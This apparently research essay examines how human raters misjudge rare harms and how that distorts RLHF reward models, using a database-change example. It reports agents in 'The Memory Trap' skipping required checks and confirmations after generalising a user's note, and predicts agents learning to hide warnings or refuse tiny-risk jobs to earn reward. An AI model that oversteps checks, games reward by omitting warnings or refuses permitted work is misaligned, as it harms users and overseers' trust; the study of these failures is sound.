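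But training also needs the size of the reward gap between two actions, which the Bradley-Terry model can estimate only from disagreement between labels. If a harmless action has a reward 5 higher than a bad one, about 1 label in 149 favours the bad one. If the other action is catastrophic and the gap is 10, as before, about 1 label in 22,000 favours it. With 100 labels for each pair, the chance that no label favours the worse action is about 51% for the bad action and 99.5% for the catastrophic one. A developer who sees 100 unanimous labels therefore can't tell whether the action was bad or catastrophic. Even with a gap of 5, the developer would need about 450 labels on one pair to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dissenting label.

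Careless answers make this worse because they put a ceiling on comparisons too, one that depends on the raters' error rate. If raters click the wrong button 1 time in 100, about 1% of the labels will favour the catastrophe, however terrible it is. A Bradley-Terry model that doesn't allow for these errors will fit a score gap of ln(99), or about 4.6, to any pair on which raters would otherwise be unanimous. With a 5% error rate, the limit is about 2.9.

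Intermediate outcomes can widen the total gap between a harmless action and a catastrophic one, since the Bradley-Terry model adds gaps together. If raters compare the harmless action with a bad one, and the bad one with the catastrophic one, the model can place the catastrophe two large gaps below the harmless action. A rare and severe harm, though, would take impractically many comparisons. Suppose 62% of raters prefer finishing on time to finishing five minutes late, which is a gap of about 0.5. A loss 40,000 times as bad as the delay needs a gap of 20,000. If each comparison can establish a gap of 4, the developer needs a chain of 5,000 comparisons.

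The chain is shorter if raters' mistakes depend on the ratio of two losses rather than the difference. If 80% of raters pick the smaller loss whenever one is twice the other, the model fits the same reward gap, about 1.4, to every doubling. The gap between losing 5 minutes and losing 50 is then about 4.6, the same as between losing 20,000 and losing 200,000. Although no rater used a scale, the learned reward falls with the logarithm of the loss, much as it does with the scale from 1 to 7.

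Comparisons between risky actions can avoid the ceiling, because near the break-even probability raters disagree often enough to be informative. But compressed probabilities distort the estimated loss. For data worth 200,000 minutes, the break-even chance should be 1 in 40,000. If the rater has a slope of 0.6 and a default of 1 in 2, a chance of about 1 in 47 million feels like 1 in 40,000. The lottery method would put the loss at 234 million minutes, more than 1,000 times too high. With a default of 1 in 1,000, the estimate would be about 2.3 million minutes, roughly 12 times too high.

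## Rare harm in the raters' own experience

Raters often judge how safe an agent is by watching its runs one after another, without being given a probability of harm. People often give a small risk too much weight when they read about it, but they tend to give it too little when they learn about it from experience, mainly because many of them never see the harm happen.

### The chance of seeing no harm

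If an action fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. For action A, the direct database change (a risk of 1 in 10,000), and action B, which copies the data first (1 in 1,000,000), the chance of seeing no loss at all is:

| Number of runs | Action A | Action B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 99% |
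| 30,000 | 5% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 90% |

A developer who collects 10,000 labelled runs of action A therefore has a 37% chance of never recording the one event that could make A the wrong choice.

A clean record does put an upper limit on the risk. The highest risk p that would still produce n clean runs 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 runs without a loss, a developer can be 95% confident that the risk is below 3 in 10,000. That limit is three times A's risk and 300 times B's, so the record is compatible with either action.

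A failure is also much stronger evidence about risk than a success. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether an action has A's risk or B's. A failure is 100 times as likely under A's risk, so a single one should change the developer's mind at once. A success is only 1.0001 times as likely under B's risk, so even 10,000 in a row favour B's risk by less than 3 to 1. A rater who feels steadily safer after each success is therefore gaining confidence much faster than the evidence justifies.

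### Learning from a few outcomes

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared people who read about risks with people who learned about them through experience. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each one as often as they liked to see a sample payoff before choosing one to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems.

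The problem most like the database change offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better on average. Of the students who read the description, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned by clicking. Across the six problems, the groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points in how often they chose the better option, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight. One of the six differences was small enough to be chance. Psychologists call the overall pattern the description-experience gap.

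Small samples explain much of it. The median student clicked 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button, and 78% of the samples contained the rare outcome less often than its probability predicts. Of the 25 students who explored the problem with the 32-point loss by clicking, all 12 who saw that loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent clicks also influenced choices more than earlier ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of the final choices, while those in the first half predicted 59%. Because a rare outcome seldom appears among the last few results, this greater weight on recent clicks further reduces its influence.

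"Rare" in this experiment meant a probability between 2.5% and 20%. Someone who draws seven times from a 10% risk has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. For action A, the chance of seeing no loss in seven runs is 99.93%, and even a rater who has reviewed 500 direct changes has a 95% chance of having seen none go wrong. If none did, the rater can miss the danger without reasoning badly, because those 500 runs contain no sign of it. A developer could also tell the rater the risk, but the rater would then have to make sense of a very small number, with the problems that brings.

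### Overestimating a risk and taking it anyway

If a developer asks raters directly how likely a rare harm is, they may overestimate it, even if they underweight it in their choices. In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, Barron and Yechiam (2009) had 24 students choose 100 times between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, which is the same loss on average. After every choice, the students saw the outcomes of both options. In the last 50 rounds, they also estimated the chance that the risky option would produce the large loss next time.

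The students estimated the chance of the loss at 27% on average, though they had experienced it 16% of the time. Anyone who believed 27% should have expected to lose 5.4 points by taking the risk, and so should have preferred to lose 3. Yet students took the risky option in 80% of these rounds. Of the 24 students, 15 both overestimated the chance of the loss and chose as if it were less likely than it was. A second study with 40 students gave similar results. Some of them played for gains, so a special willingness to gamble over losses can't be the whole explanation.

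Just after a large loss, students chose more cautiously, even though they thought another loss was less likely. Over the whole game, they took the risky option 56% of the time just after a large loss and 77% of the time after other rounds. When asked for estimates, they put the chance of another loss at 18% just after a loss and 28% otherwise. Barron and Yechiam found the same pattern outside the laboratory. Immediately after a suicide bombing, people thought the risk had fallen but behaved more cautiously.

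Raters who have just seen a deleted database might therefore favour the careful agent for a while and then drift back, even though the risk never changed. If a developer asked them for probabilities, their estimates would suggest a different view of the risk than their choices did. The developer couldn't use the estimates to correct the choices without knowing how the errors in the two are related. In most rounds, however, students who thought the loss more likely were less inclined to risk it.

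### Judging a decision by its result

People judge a decision partly by its outcome, even when they know the exact risk. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a man with a heart condition whose doctor chose a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind decisions like this from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The doctor's decision averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

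Outcome bias is hard to notice in oneself. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no but still rated successful decisions higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had favoured the successes. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment online with 692 people and again found the bias. Telling raters to ignore the outcome may not prevent the bias.

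People also judge a decision by how the rejected option would have turned out. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. In the database example, both effects usually favour action A, because the direct change almost always turns out well and the copy almost always proves unnecessary.

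Outcomes can be legitimate evidence of risk. If raters don't know how dangerous a command was, a lost database is a good reason to think it was dangerous. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by giving people all the information the decision-maker had. Raters of AI agents seldom have all that information, so they should lower an agent's rating after a loss. The mistake is to raise the rating by nearly as much after a success, because a success is expected whether the risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000.

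### Near misses

Some successful runs contain a warning. An agent might send a deletion command to the live database and fail only because its access token had just expired. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. They argue that organisations don't learn from near misses because managers count them as successes and so feel safer afterwards.

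Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later studied how near misses can either increase or reduce risk-taking, using cases such as hurricane evacuation and deep-water drilling. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risk. A rater who sees only that the task is finished and the data is intact will probably interpret a near miss that way.

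Near misses are some of the best evidence available about rare harm. Suppose A's risk of 1 in 10,000 combines a 1 in 100 chance that the agent issues a dangerous command with a 1 in 100 chance that such a command reaches the live data. A set of 1,000 runs will probably contain no lost database but about 10 dangerous commands. A developer could estimate each chance from a few thousand trials, testing the dangerous commands on a dummy system, whereas estimating the whole risk directly would take hundreds of thousands of runs. This works only if somebody notices the commands and labels them as failures. If raters approve those runs because nothing went wrong, training will reward the behaviour that eventually destroys a database.

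### Result or quality of decision

How much of this matters for training depends on what raters mean when they prefer one run to another. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, contrast two possibilities. Most RLHF research assumes that people prefer the run with the higher total reward. Under this assumption, a person who bought a lottery ticket and won made a better choice than one who kept the money. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead prefer the run with less regret, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available:

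regret(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

V*(s) is the total reward an agent can expect from situation s if it acts as well as possible, and Q*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. If the data is worth 200,000 minutes, action A has a regret of 14.8 minutes and B has none, but if the data is worth 20,000 minutes, B has a regret of 3.02 minutes and A has none. These regrets are the same whether or not the data survived in the run the rater saw.

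A rater who judges by results will give very different labels. If each comparison shows one real run of each action, this rater prefers A about 9,999 times in 10,000. A reward model that scores only the action will put A ahead by ln(9,999), or about 9.2, even if the data is worth 200 million minutes. A reward model that also takes the outcome as input will learn that losing the data is worse than a delay, but it can't learn how much worse from error-free answers.

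Knox and colleagues proved this with a simple choice. A safe action always earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. People who prefer better results rank winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risky action is worth taking only when the prize is 11. Preferences based on regret distinguish the two cases, because they favour the risky action, win or lose, exactly when the prize is above 10.

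They then tested the idea on small simulated grids. An agent could end its task in a safe square worth 50 or in a risky one with a 50% chance of each of two payoffs, and every other move cost 1. For each of four pairs of payoffs, a computer labelled 3,000 pairs of short runs on each of 10 grids, using one of the two kinds of preference. The table shows on how many grids the learned reward led to nearly the best possible behaviour:

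| Payoffs in the risky square | Regret | Results, no random errors | Results, with random errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or −50 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 or −1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 or −50 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 or −1,000 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The last two rows are the hard cases because an agent has to know the sizes of the payoffs to choose correctly. In both, winning is better than the safe square and losing is worse, but the risky square is worth 475 on average in one and −450 in the other. Random errors can reveal the sizes, as they can in other noisy comparisons, but they helped in only one of the two cases.

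The test shows what regret-based labels could achieve, but not that people give them. A computer that knew the best decision produced every label, and the risks were all 50%. Knox and colleagues did collect human preferences, and the regret model predicted them better, but only in a delivery game where the result of every action was certain. They suspect that people can judge by either standard, depending on the instructions and how the comparison is presented. The outcome bias experiments suggest that people asked to judge a decision will let its result influence their judgment.

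Judging by regret also requires the rater to know more. To see that A was the worse decision in a run that went well, the rater still has to judge a tiny probability and weigh it against the size of the loss.

### Simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots with hindsight simulation, which shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge. That outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot isn't rewarded for raising false hopes.

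The human study tested two finished chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given in hindsight. The 200 participants shopped for products that met certain requirements, and could ask a chatbot about features and prices. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether their product was suitable. Buyers could then return the product. The true value of a decision was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

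| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Purchases returned | 64% | 23% |

This time the raters were people, and the benefit was large. The raters liked both chatbots equally well at first, so immediate ratings couldn't have identified the better one.

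The method is less useful for rare harm, which none of the experiments involved. Liang and colleagues trained on 10,000 comparisons for each task. If each comparison included one simulated direct change to a database, and losses occurred at their true rate, there would be a 37% chance that no rater saw a loss.

A developer could make the simulator produce losses much more often, but if raters still judge by results, their labels will depend on how often the developer chose to show a loss. If half of the simulated direct changes destroy the data, raters will prefer B half of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model will give the two actions equal rewards. If a quarter do, A's reward will be higher by 1.1. Weighting each label to restore the true rate (1/5,000 for a loss shown half of the time) doesn't solve this, because it also restores the original preference for A of 9,999 to 1.

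The weights work if raters say how bad each outcome is instead of which run they prefer. If half of the runs end in a loss of 200,000 minutes and those runs get a weight of 1/5,000, the expected loss is 20 minutes, which is correct for A. The developer must already know the true probability to calculate the weight, so raters contribute only their judgment of severity.

### Overlooking what rarely appears

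So far we have assumed that raters notice any visible harm. That is reasonable for a missing database, but a dangerous command in the middle of a long log is easier to overlook, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1 in 100 did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) explains that when targets are rare, searchers usually raise fewer false alarms as well as finding fewer targets. That suggests they demand more evidence before reporting a target and give up sooner when they don't see one.

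People miss even rarer targets more often. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a game with 78 kinds of forbidden item in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. A rate of 0.15% is still 15 times the chance of a loss under action A.

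Experienced people make such misses too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 cancer cases to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of them.

Reading an agent's log isn't the same as searching an image, and some laboratory misses are only hasty responses that people correct when given the chance. But if the effect is about as strong when raters read logs, near misses become less useful. If 100 of 10,000 runs each contained a dangerous command, raters would miss about 30 of them. Adding known examples and telling raters when they miss one can help, though in recent experiments the benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target researchers had added. A rater trained to notice deletion commands might still overlook an access token with far too many permissions.

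### Approving one command after another

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence. In the study it describes, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it.

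Testers also became less careful. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because it published them to justify replacing most human approvals in its own product with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with code they depend on. The study is therefore weaker evidence about developers at work, but raters, like the testers, don't depend on the code they review. Raters would also see dangerous commands much less often than once per session.

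Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command, while the same users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Most commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Plans also give people more to disagree with, so closer attention to plans may explain only part of the difference. Even so, a rater is probably more likely to object to a plan to change a live database without a backup than to notice the missing backup fifty commands later.

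## What distorted comparisons teach a reward model and an agent

A reward model cannot record that a rater misjudged a probability. If raters avoid an action because they give its tiny risk too much weight, a training method that assumes expected utility can match their answers only by treating the harm as worse than any of them thinks it is. The agent then acts on that exaggerated estimate of the harm.

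### How a weight becomes a value

Suppose a rater thinks losing a database is as bad as a delay of L minutes, and gives a chance p of that loss the decision weight w(p). If a developer uses the lottery method, the certain delay t at which the rater is indifferent satisfies

t = w(p) × L

A learner (here, any method that works out values from people's choices) that assumes expected utility uses p where the rater used w(p). It looks for the loss L̂ that would explain the same delay:

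t = p × L̂, so L̂ = L × w(p)/p

The learned penalty is therefore the true penalty multiplied by the weight and divided by the probability. If the weight is twice the probability, the learned penalty is twice the true one. If the rater ignores the risk, the weight is zero, so the learned penalty is zero too.

The error in the learned penalty can be very large for rare harms because the learner divides by the harm's very small probability. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that small biases in behaviour, if chosen to do the most damage, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which the error is at most proportional to the error in the learner's model of the person. This limit is reassuring only if the constant of proportionality is modest. A rater who gives a 1 in 10,000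 chance a weight of 1.45% is off by less than 1.5 percentage points, but the learned penalty is 145 times too high.

### How large the error can be

The 1.45% comes from the same formula for decision weights as before, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ). Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived it from axioms about choices between gambles. He plotted it for chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 with γ at 0.65, a milder distortion than the 0.5 used earlier. For data that would take 200,000 minutes to rebuild, the curve gives:

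| | Risk of 1 in 10,000 | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | 20 min | 0.2 min |
| Decision weight | 1.45% | 0.40% |
| Longest delay the rater would accept to avoid the risk | 2,900 min | 810 min |
| Penalty the learner infers | 29 million min | 810 million min |
| Learned penalty divided by the true one | 145 | 4,000 |

The larger risk is 100 times the smaller one, but its weight is only 3.6 times as large. Prelec wanted the curve to have this property because two chances in a million feel no different from one.

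No single penalty fits both columns. Suppose a reward model is trained only on risks of 1 in 10,000 and learns a penalty of 29 million minutes. An agent that multiplies this penalty by the true probability will spend up to 29 minutes avoiding a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. That is far more than the expected loss of 0.2 minutes and far less than the 810 minutes the rater would accept. If the training data contains both risks, the learned penalty will fall between the penalties that fit each risk alone, at a point that depends on how many comparisons of each kind the developer collected.

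The error also affects decisions that involve no risk. If a database is already damaged, and repairing it would take a million minutes while rebuilding it from scratch would take 200,000, an agent with a penalty of 29 million minutes for losing the data will choose the repair. The rater would rebuild it, because the distortion affected only how they weighed a small chance.

These figures are not measurements. al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010), in *Probability Weighting Functions*, point out that the ratio of weight to probability on Prelec's curve grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. With γ at 0.65, a rater would accept a five-minute delay to avoid a 1 in 25 quadrillion chance of losing the data, which is hard to believe. The two also collect evidence that people often ignore very small risks. For example, many drivers run red lights to save a minute at most, although doing so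 can kill them. Prelec's curve can't describe raters who ignore risks this way.

### Evidence from drivers and simulated raters

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, observed human choices that could mislead a learner in this way. They asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Stopping meant paying a late fee. Accelerating meant a $500 ticket if the light turned red, which had a 5% chance of happening in one condition. Most people stopped in that condition, even though accelerating had the higher expected reward.

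The expected cost of the ticket was $25, so the late fee must have been higher than that. A learner that wasn't given the price of the ticket, and assumed that drivers maximise expected reward, would infer that it cost more than $500. Kwon and colleagues gave their models the true prices, which ruled out this mistake. Their expected-reward model could then explain the stopping only by treating the drivers as more random than they were, and it predicted their choices poorly. A model with distorted probabilities and values predicted them much better. In that model, drivers stopped partly because they exaggerated the chance of a red light and partly because they exaggerated the cost of running it.

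Some participants may have disliked the idea of running a red light, whatever the fine. That would be a value rather than a distortion, and we can't tell the two apart from the choices alone. A 5% chance is also 500 times the risk of changing the database directly. When the expected rewards were far apart, people chose the better option 93% of the time, so distortions of this size may matter mainly in close decisions.

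Tung and colleagues used the simulated robot among pedestrians to test what happens when a learner trains on such choices. The robot had seven possible moves, including going forward, slowing down and turning. For each move in each scene, they ran the simulation 50 times and recorded five features of the result, such as progress towards the goal and the number of collisions. Simulated raters then compared moves. Some used expected utility, while others used distorted probability weights and gave losses extra weight.

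One learner assumed expected utility, and the other allowed for the distortions. The researchers measured how much worse each learner's move was than the one the simulated rater would have chosen. With distorted raters, the learner that allowed for distortion improved steadily as it received more comparisons, while the other's error stayed higher. With undistorted raters, the simpler learner did better, because the other learner's extra parameters made its learning less efficient.

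This supports the point that a learner does better when its assumptions match the rater, but it is weaker evidence about rare harm. The study used simulated raters, not human subjects, and measured error against each rater's own choices, including any distortions. A low error therefore means that the robot agreed with the rater, not that it gave collisions the right weight. Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility learner distorted the rewards to explain the risky choices, but they report its errors, not the collision penalty it learned. The distorted raters also differed from the others in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of probability weights.

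Fifty runs are also too few to represent a very rare event. A collision with a 1 in 10,000 chance per run has a 99.5% chance of never appearing in 50 runs. If it appears once, it counts as a 1 in 50 chance, which is 200 times too high. The smallest nonzero risk in the experiment was therefore 2%. Even the most distorted raters would overweight a 2% risk by a factor of only about seven, compared with 480 for a risk of 1 in 10,000.

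Learning from a biased person can give a worse estimate of the reward than ignoring their behaviour altogether, if the learner assumes the person is rational apart from random errors. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, showed this by simulating people with biases such as pessimism and short-sightedness in small artificial problems where the true reward was known. The simulated people demonstrated actions rather than comparing them, but the developer's problem is similar, and comparisons with a strong, unrecognised distortion may be worse than no comparisons.

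### When the reward model scores the action

The robot experiment assigned rewards to outcomes, and the simulation supplied the probability of each outcome. A reward model for a language model usually scores the response or action itself. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) writes this reward as r(x, y), where x is the context and y is the candidate response, with no separate term for the probability of harm. The reward model scores a description of the action, so if neither that description nor its context reveals the risk, a safe change and a dangerous one get the same score.

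This causes errors even if every rater is perfect. Suppose half of all databases have a hidden protection. A direct change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the data without the protection and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance with it. Making a copy takes five minutes and leaves a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 either way. Raters who know which databases are protected prefer the copy for the unprotected ones and the direct change for the others. If the reward model can't distinguish the databases, it receives an even split of preferences and scores the two actions equally. But for data worth 200,000 minutes, always making a copy saves about 95 minutes per job on average, because it saves 195 minutes in half the cases and loses 5 in the rest.

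Stating the probability in the description would help, but the reward model would then learn how raters respond to that statement. If raters treat 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 alike, their comparisons won't train it to score the two differently. The agent must also do tasks for which nobody has calculated a probability, and for those the reward model can use only cues such as a deletion command or the word "backup".

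An even split is ambiguous for another reason. According to Xing, it may mean that two responses are almost equally good, or that one is much better in a way that raters rarely notice. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing also constructed an example in which most raters judge every pair correctly and the learned ranking is still wrong. It fits the database if we add an action C, which takes the extra five minutes but makes no copy:

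| Pair | Better action, data worth 200,000 min | Raters who choose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (direct change) or B (copy first) | B, by 14.8 min | 60% |
| B (copy first) or C (slow, no copy) | B, by 19.8 min | 60% |
| A (direct change) or C (slow, no copy) | A, by 5 min | 88% |

The percentages are assumptions about raters who notice a wasted five minutes much more readily than a missing copy. With equal numbers of each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards put A ahead of B by about 0.12, because the direct change beats C so often that this outweighs the modest majority that preferred the copy. An agent that maximises this reward will change the database directly, although most raters who compared the two actions chose the copy.

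Xing looked for signs of such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers. No single set of scores could fully explain the votes, but the mismatch was small, and differences between the voters or their questions could also have caused it. Ordinary chatbot votes aren't a good test for rare harm because raters can see most of what matters in the answers.

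### From the rater's error to the agent's behaviour

Alarmed raters may not produce a careful agent, because they can teach it to avoid mentioning danger. Suppose 90% of them prefer an agent that declines a job to one that warns of possible data loss and then does it. The reward model will learn a reward gap of about 2.2 between the two, and if the raters neglect probability, the gap will be the same for a risk of 1 in 100 as for a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. The agent can increase its reward by refusing the job, which wastes the user's time if the risk is tiny. But it may earn just as much reward by doing the job without the warning, which is worse than either original option because the risk remains and the user doesn't know about it. This is a prediction from how reward models work, and none of the experiments here tested it.

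Raters who dismiss small risks teach the agent that only speed matters, and so do insensitive raters when every option has some risk. The agent may then take greater risks than the raters intended. They compared a direct change with a copy, but during training the agent can try many other ways of doing the job, and the reward model scores the fastest one highest. If skipping another check saves one minute and raises the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected loss rises from 20 minutes to 2,000, but the reward still goes up because it reflects only the minute saved. Insensitive raters will accept a long delay for an option with no risk, however, so their agent may learn to prefer any option described as safe.

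Underweighting can also vary in degree. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026), a paper on robots that explore hazardous places, applies Prelec's curve to the robot's own evaluation of paths. Values of γ below 1 make the robot more conservative about rare hazards, and values above 1 can make it more aggressive. A rater with a γ of 1.2 would give a 1 in 10,000 chance a weight of about 1 in 1.7 million. A learner trained on this rater's choices would value data worth 200,000 minutes at about 1,160 minutes, and the agent would have no reason to make a copy.

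The penalty is also too small because careless answers put a ceiling on the gap measured by comparing outcomes that are certain to happen. If that ceiling is 4.6 and a five-minute delay has a gap of 0.5, as in the earlier examples, losing the database counts as only about 46 minutes of delay. An agent that weighs this penalty by its probability will accept a risk of up to 11% of losing the database to save five minutes.

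The two kinds of question therefore lead to opposite errors. Raters who compare certain outcomes can make the loss of the database look like 46 minutes, and raters who overweight a 1 in 10,000 risk can make the same loss look like 29 million. A developer who combined both datasets couldn't count on the errors cancelling out. (Training the agent to concentrate on its worst outcomes wouldn't correct either penalty.)

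### Permission that spreads to other tasks

Even a correct judgment can cause harm if the agent applies it too widely. If rebuilding a database takes 20,000 minutes, raters are right to prefer the direct change at a risk of 1 in 10,000. But an agent that mostly sees databases like this may learn that copies aren't worth the time, and skip them even when rebuilding would take 200,000 minutes.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found something similar in agents that keep notes between sessions. They gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later. The researchers then loaded that note into new sessions with much more serious tasks. In one, the agent had to route a $1.2 million payment run, and the right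 response was to check with the user because nobody had verified the account. A language model rated the stakes of all the tasks on a ten-point scale, and the median was 2 for the chores and 9 for the 300 later tasks.

Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never acted before making the necessary check. With notes, Sonnet acted too early in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%. The effect was about as strong in everyday tasks as in coding, although the everyday tasks all involved code too. Agents failed to ask the user and also skipped safety checks they could have made on their own.

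Most notes had turned a request about one chore into a general rule. A language model judged 93% of 599 notes to be broader than what the user had said. The two models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs when Liang and colleagues gave them the full transcript of the chore instead of a note, so careless note-taking wasn't the only problem.

A request for speed had a similar effect. When users asked agents to prioritise speed during a chore, only 32 of 575 notes limited the request to that chore. On coding tasks where the agent could find the problem by running its own check, these notes made Sonnet skip the check in 72% of runs, compared with 66% after a user told it to stop asking for confirmation.

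This is only an analogy for reward training, because the agents read the notes as instructions at the start of a session and the models themselves did not change. The researchers also designed the scenarios to bring out harmful behaviour, and tested mostly models from one developer. Reward training uses many examples, so a developer can include high-stakes tasks alongside the chores. The labels for those tasks would still have to come from raters who can judge when a small risk is worth taking to save five minutes.

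## Better questions about small probabilities

If a developer knows how likely a harm is, a clearer question may help raters judge it. Researchers who study what people will pay for safety have long looked for clearer questions, because they can't use answers that barely change with the size of the risk. They have shown small risks in pictures, added them up over a lifetime and broken them into steps.

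### Drawing the risk

Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, tested three visual aids in a survey about car air bags. Some people read that a side-impact air bag would cut their annual chance of dying in a crash from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000, and others read that it would cut it from 2 to 1.5 in 10,000. The first reduction is twice as large, so people should be willing to pay about twice as much for it.

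Before the telephone interview, most participants received one of three visual aids by post. One was a sheet of 25,000 dots. The other two were ladders of risks, marked with familiar dangers such as being killed by lightning. One ladder had a linear scale and the other a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold change in risk covers the same distance. A fourth group received no aid.

The Environmental Law Institute's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999) contains a preliminary analysis of 1,104 interviews. The last column below extends each result to a hundredfold difference in risk, assuming that every doubling of the risk has the same effect:

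| Visual aid | Payment ratio for a twofold difference | Implied ratio for a hundredfold difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25,000 dots | 1.92 | 77 |
| Logarithmic scale | 1.65 | 28 |
| Linear scale | 1.37 | 8 |
| None | 1.10 | 2 |

In the final paper, payments varied with the size of the reduction when people had any of the three aids, but not when they had none. Only with the dots and the logarithmic scale were payments consistent with being strictly proportional to the reduction.

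That would help a developer who uses the lottery method. The preliminary equations imply that a typical person shown the dots would pay about $159 for the smaller reduction and $305 for the larger one. Dividing each amount by the reduction in risk gives nearly equal values per death, $3.2 million and $3.1 million. Without an aid, the two values are $4.7 million and $2.6 million.

The ranking of the aids is uncertain. With 275 people in the dots group, the 95% confidence interval for its ratio runs from about 1.3 to 2.9. The difference between the dots and the logarithmic scale could easily be due to chance, and even the difference between the dots and no aid is only borderline significant. Comparing a risk to something familiar doesn't always help. In an earlier survey, Hammitt and Graham compared a risk of 20 in 100,000 to 105 minutes in a year, and people who heard this were no more sensitive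 to the size of the risk than people who didn't.

A sheet of 25,000 dots is also too small for the database example. Action A's risk of 1 in 10,000 would be two and a half dots, and action B's risk of 1 in 1,000,000 would be a fortieth of a dot. A developer would need 40 sheets to show B's risk as a single dot, with 100 dots for A. A logarithmic scale can fit both risks on one page, but it puts them as far apart as 1 in 100 and certainty, and a rater could easily misjudge how many minutes that distance is worth.

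### Frightening harms in words, tables and graphs

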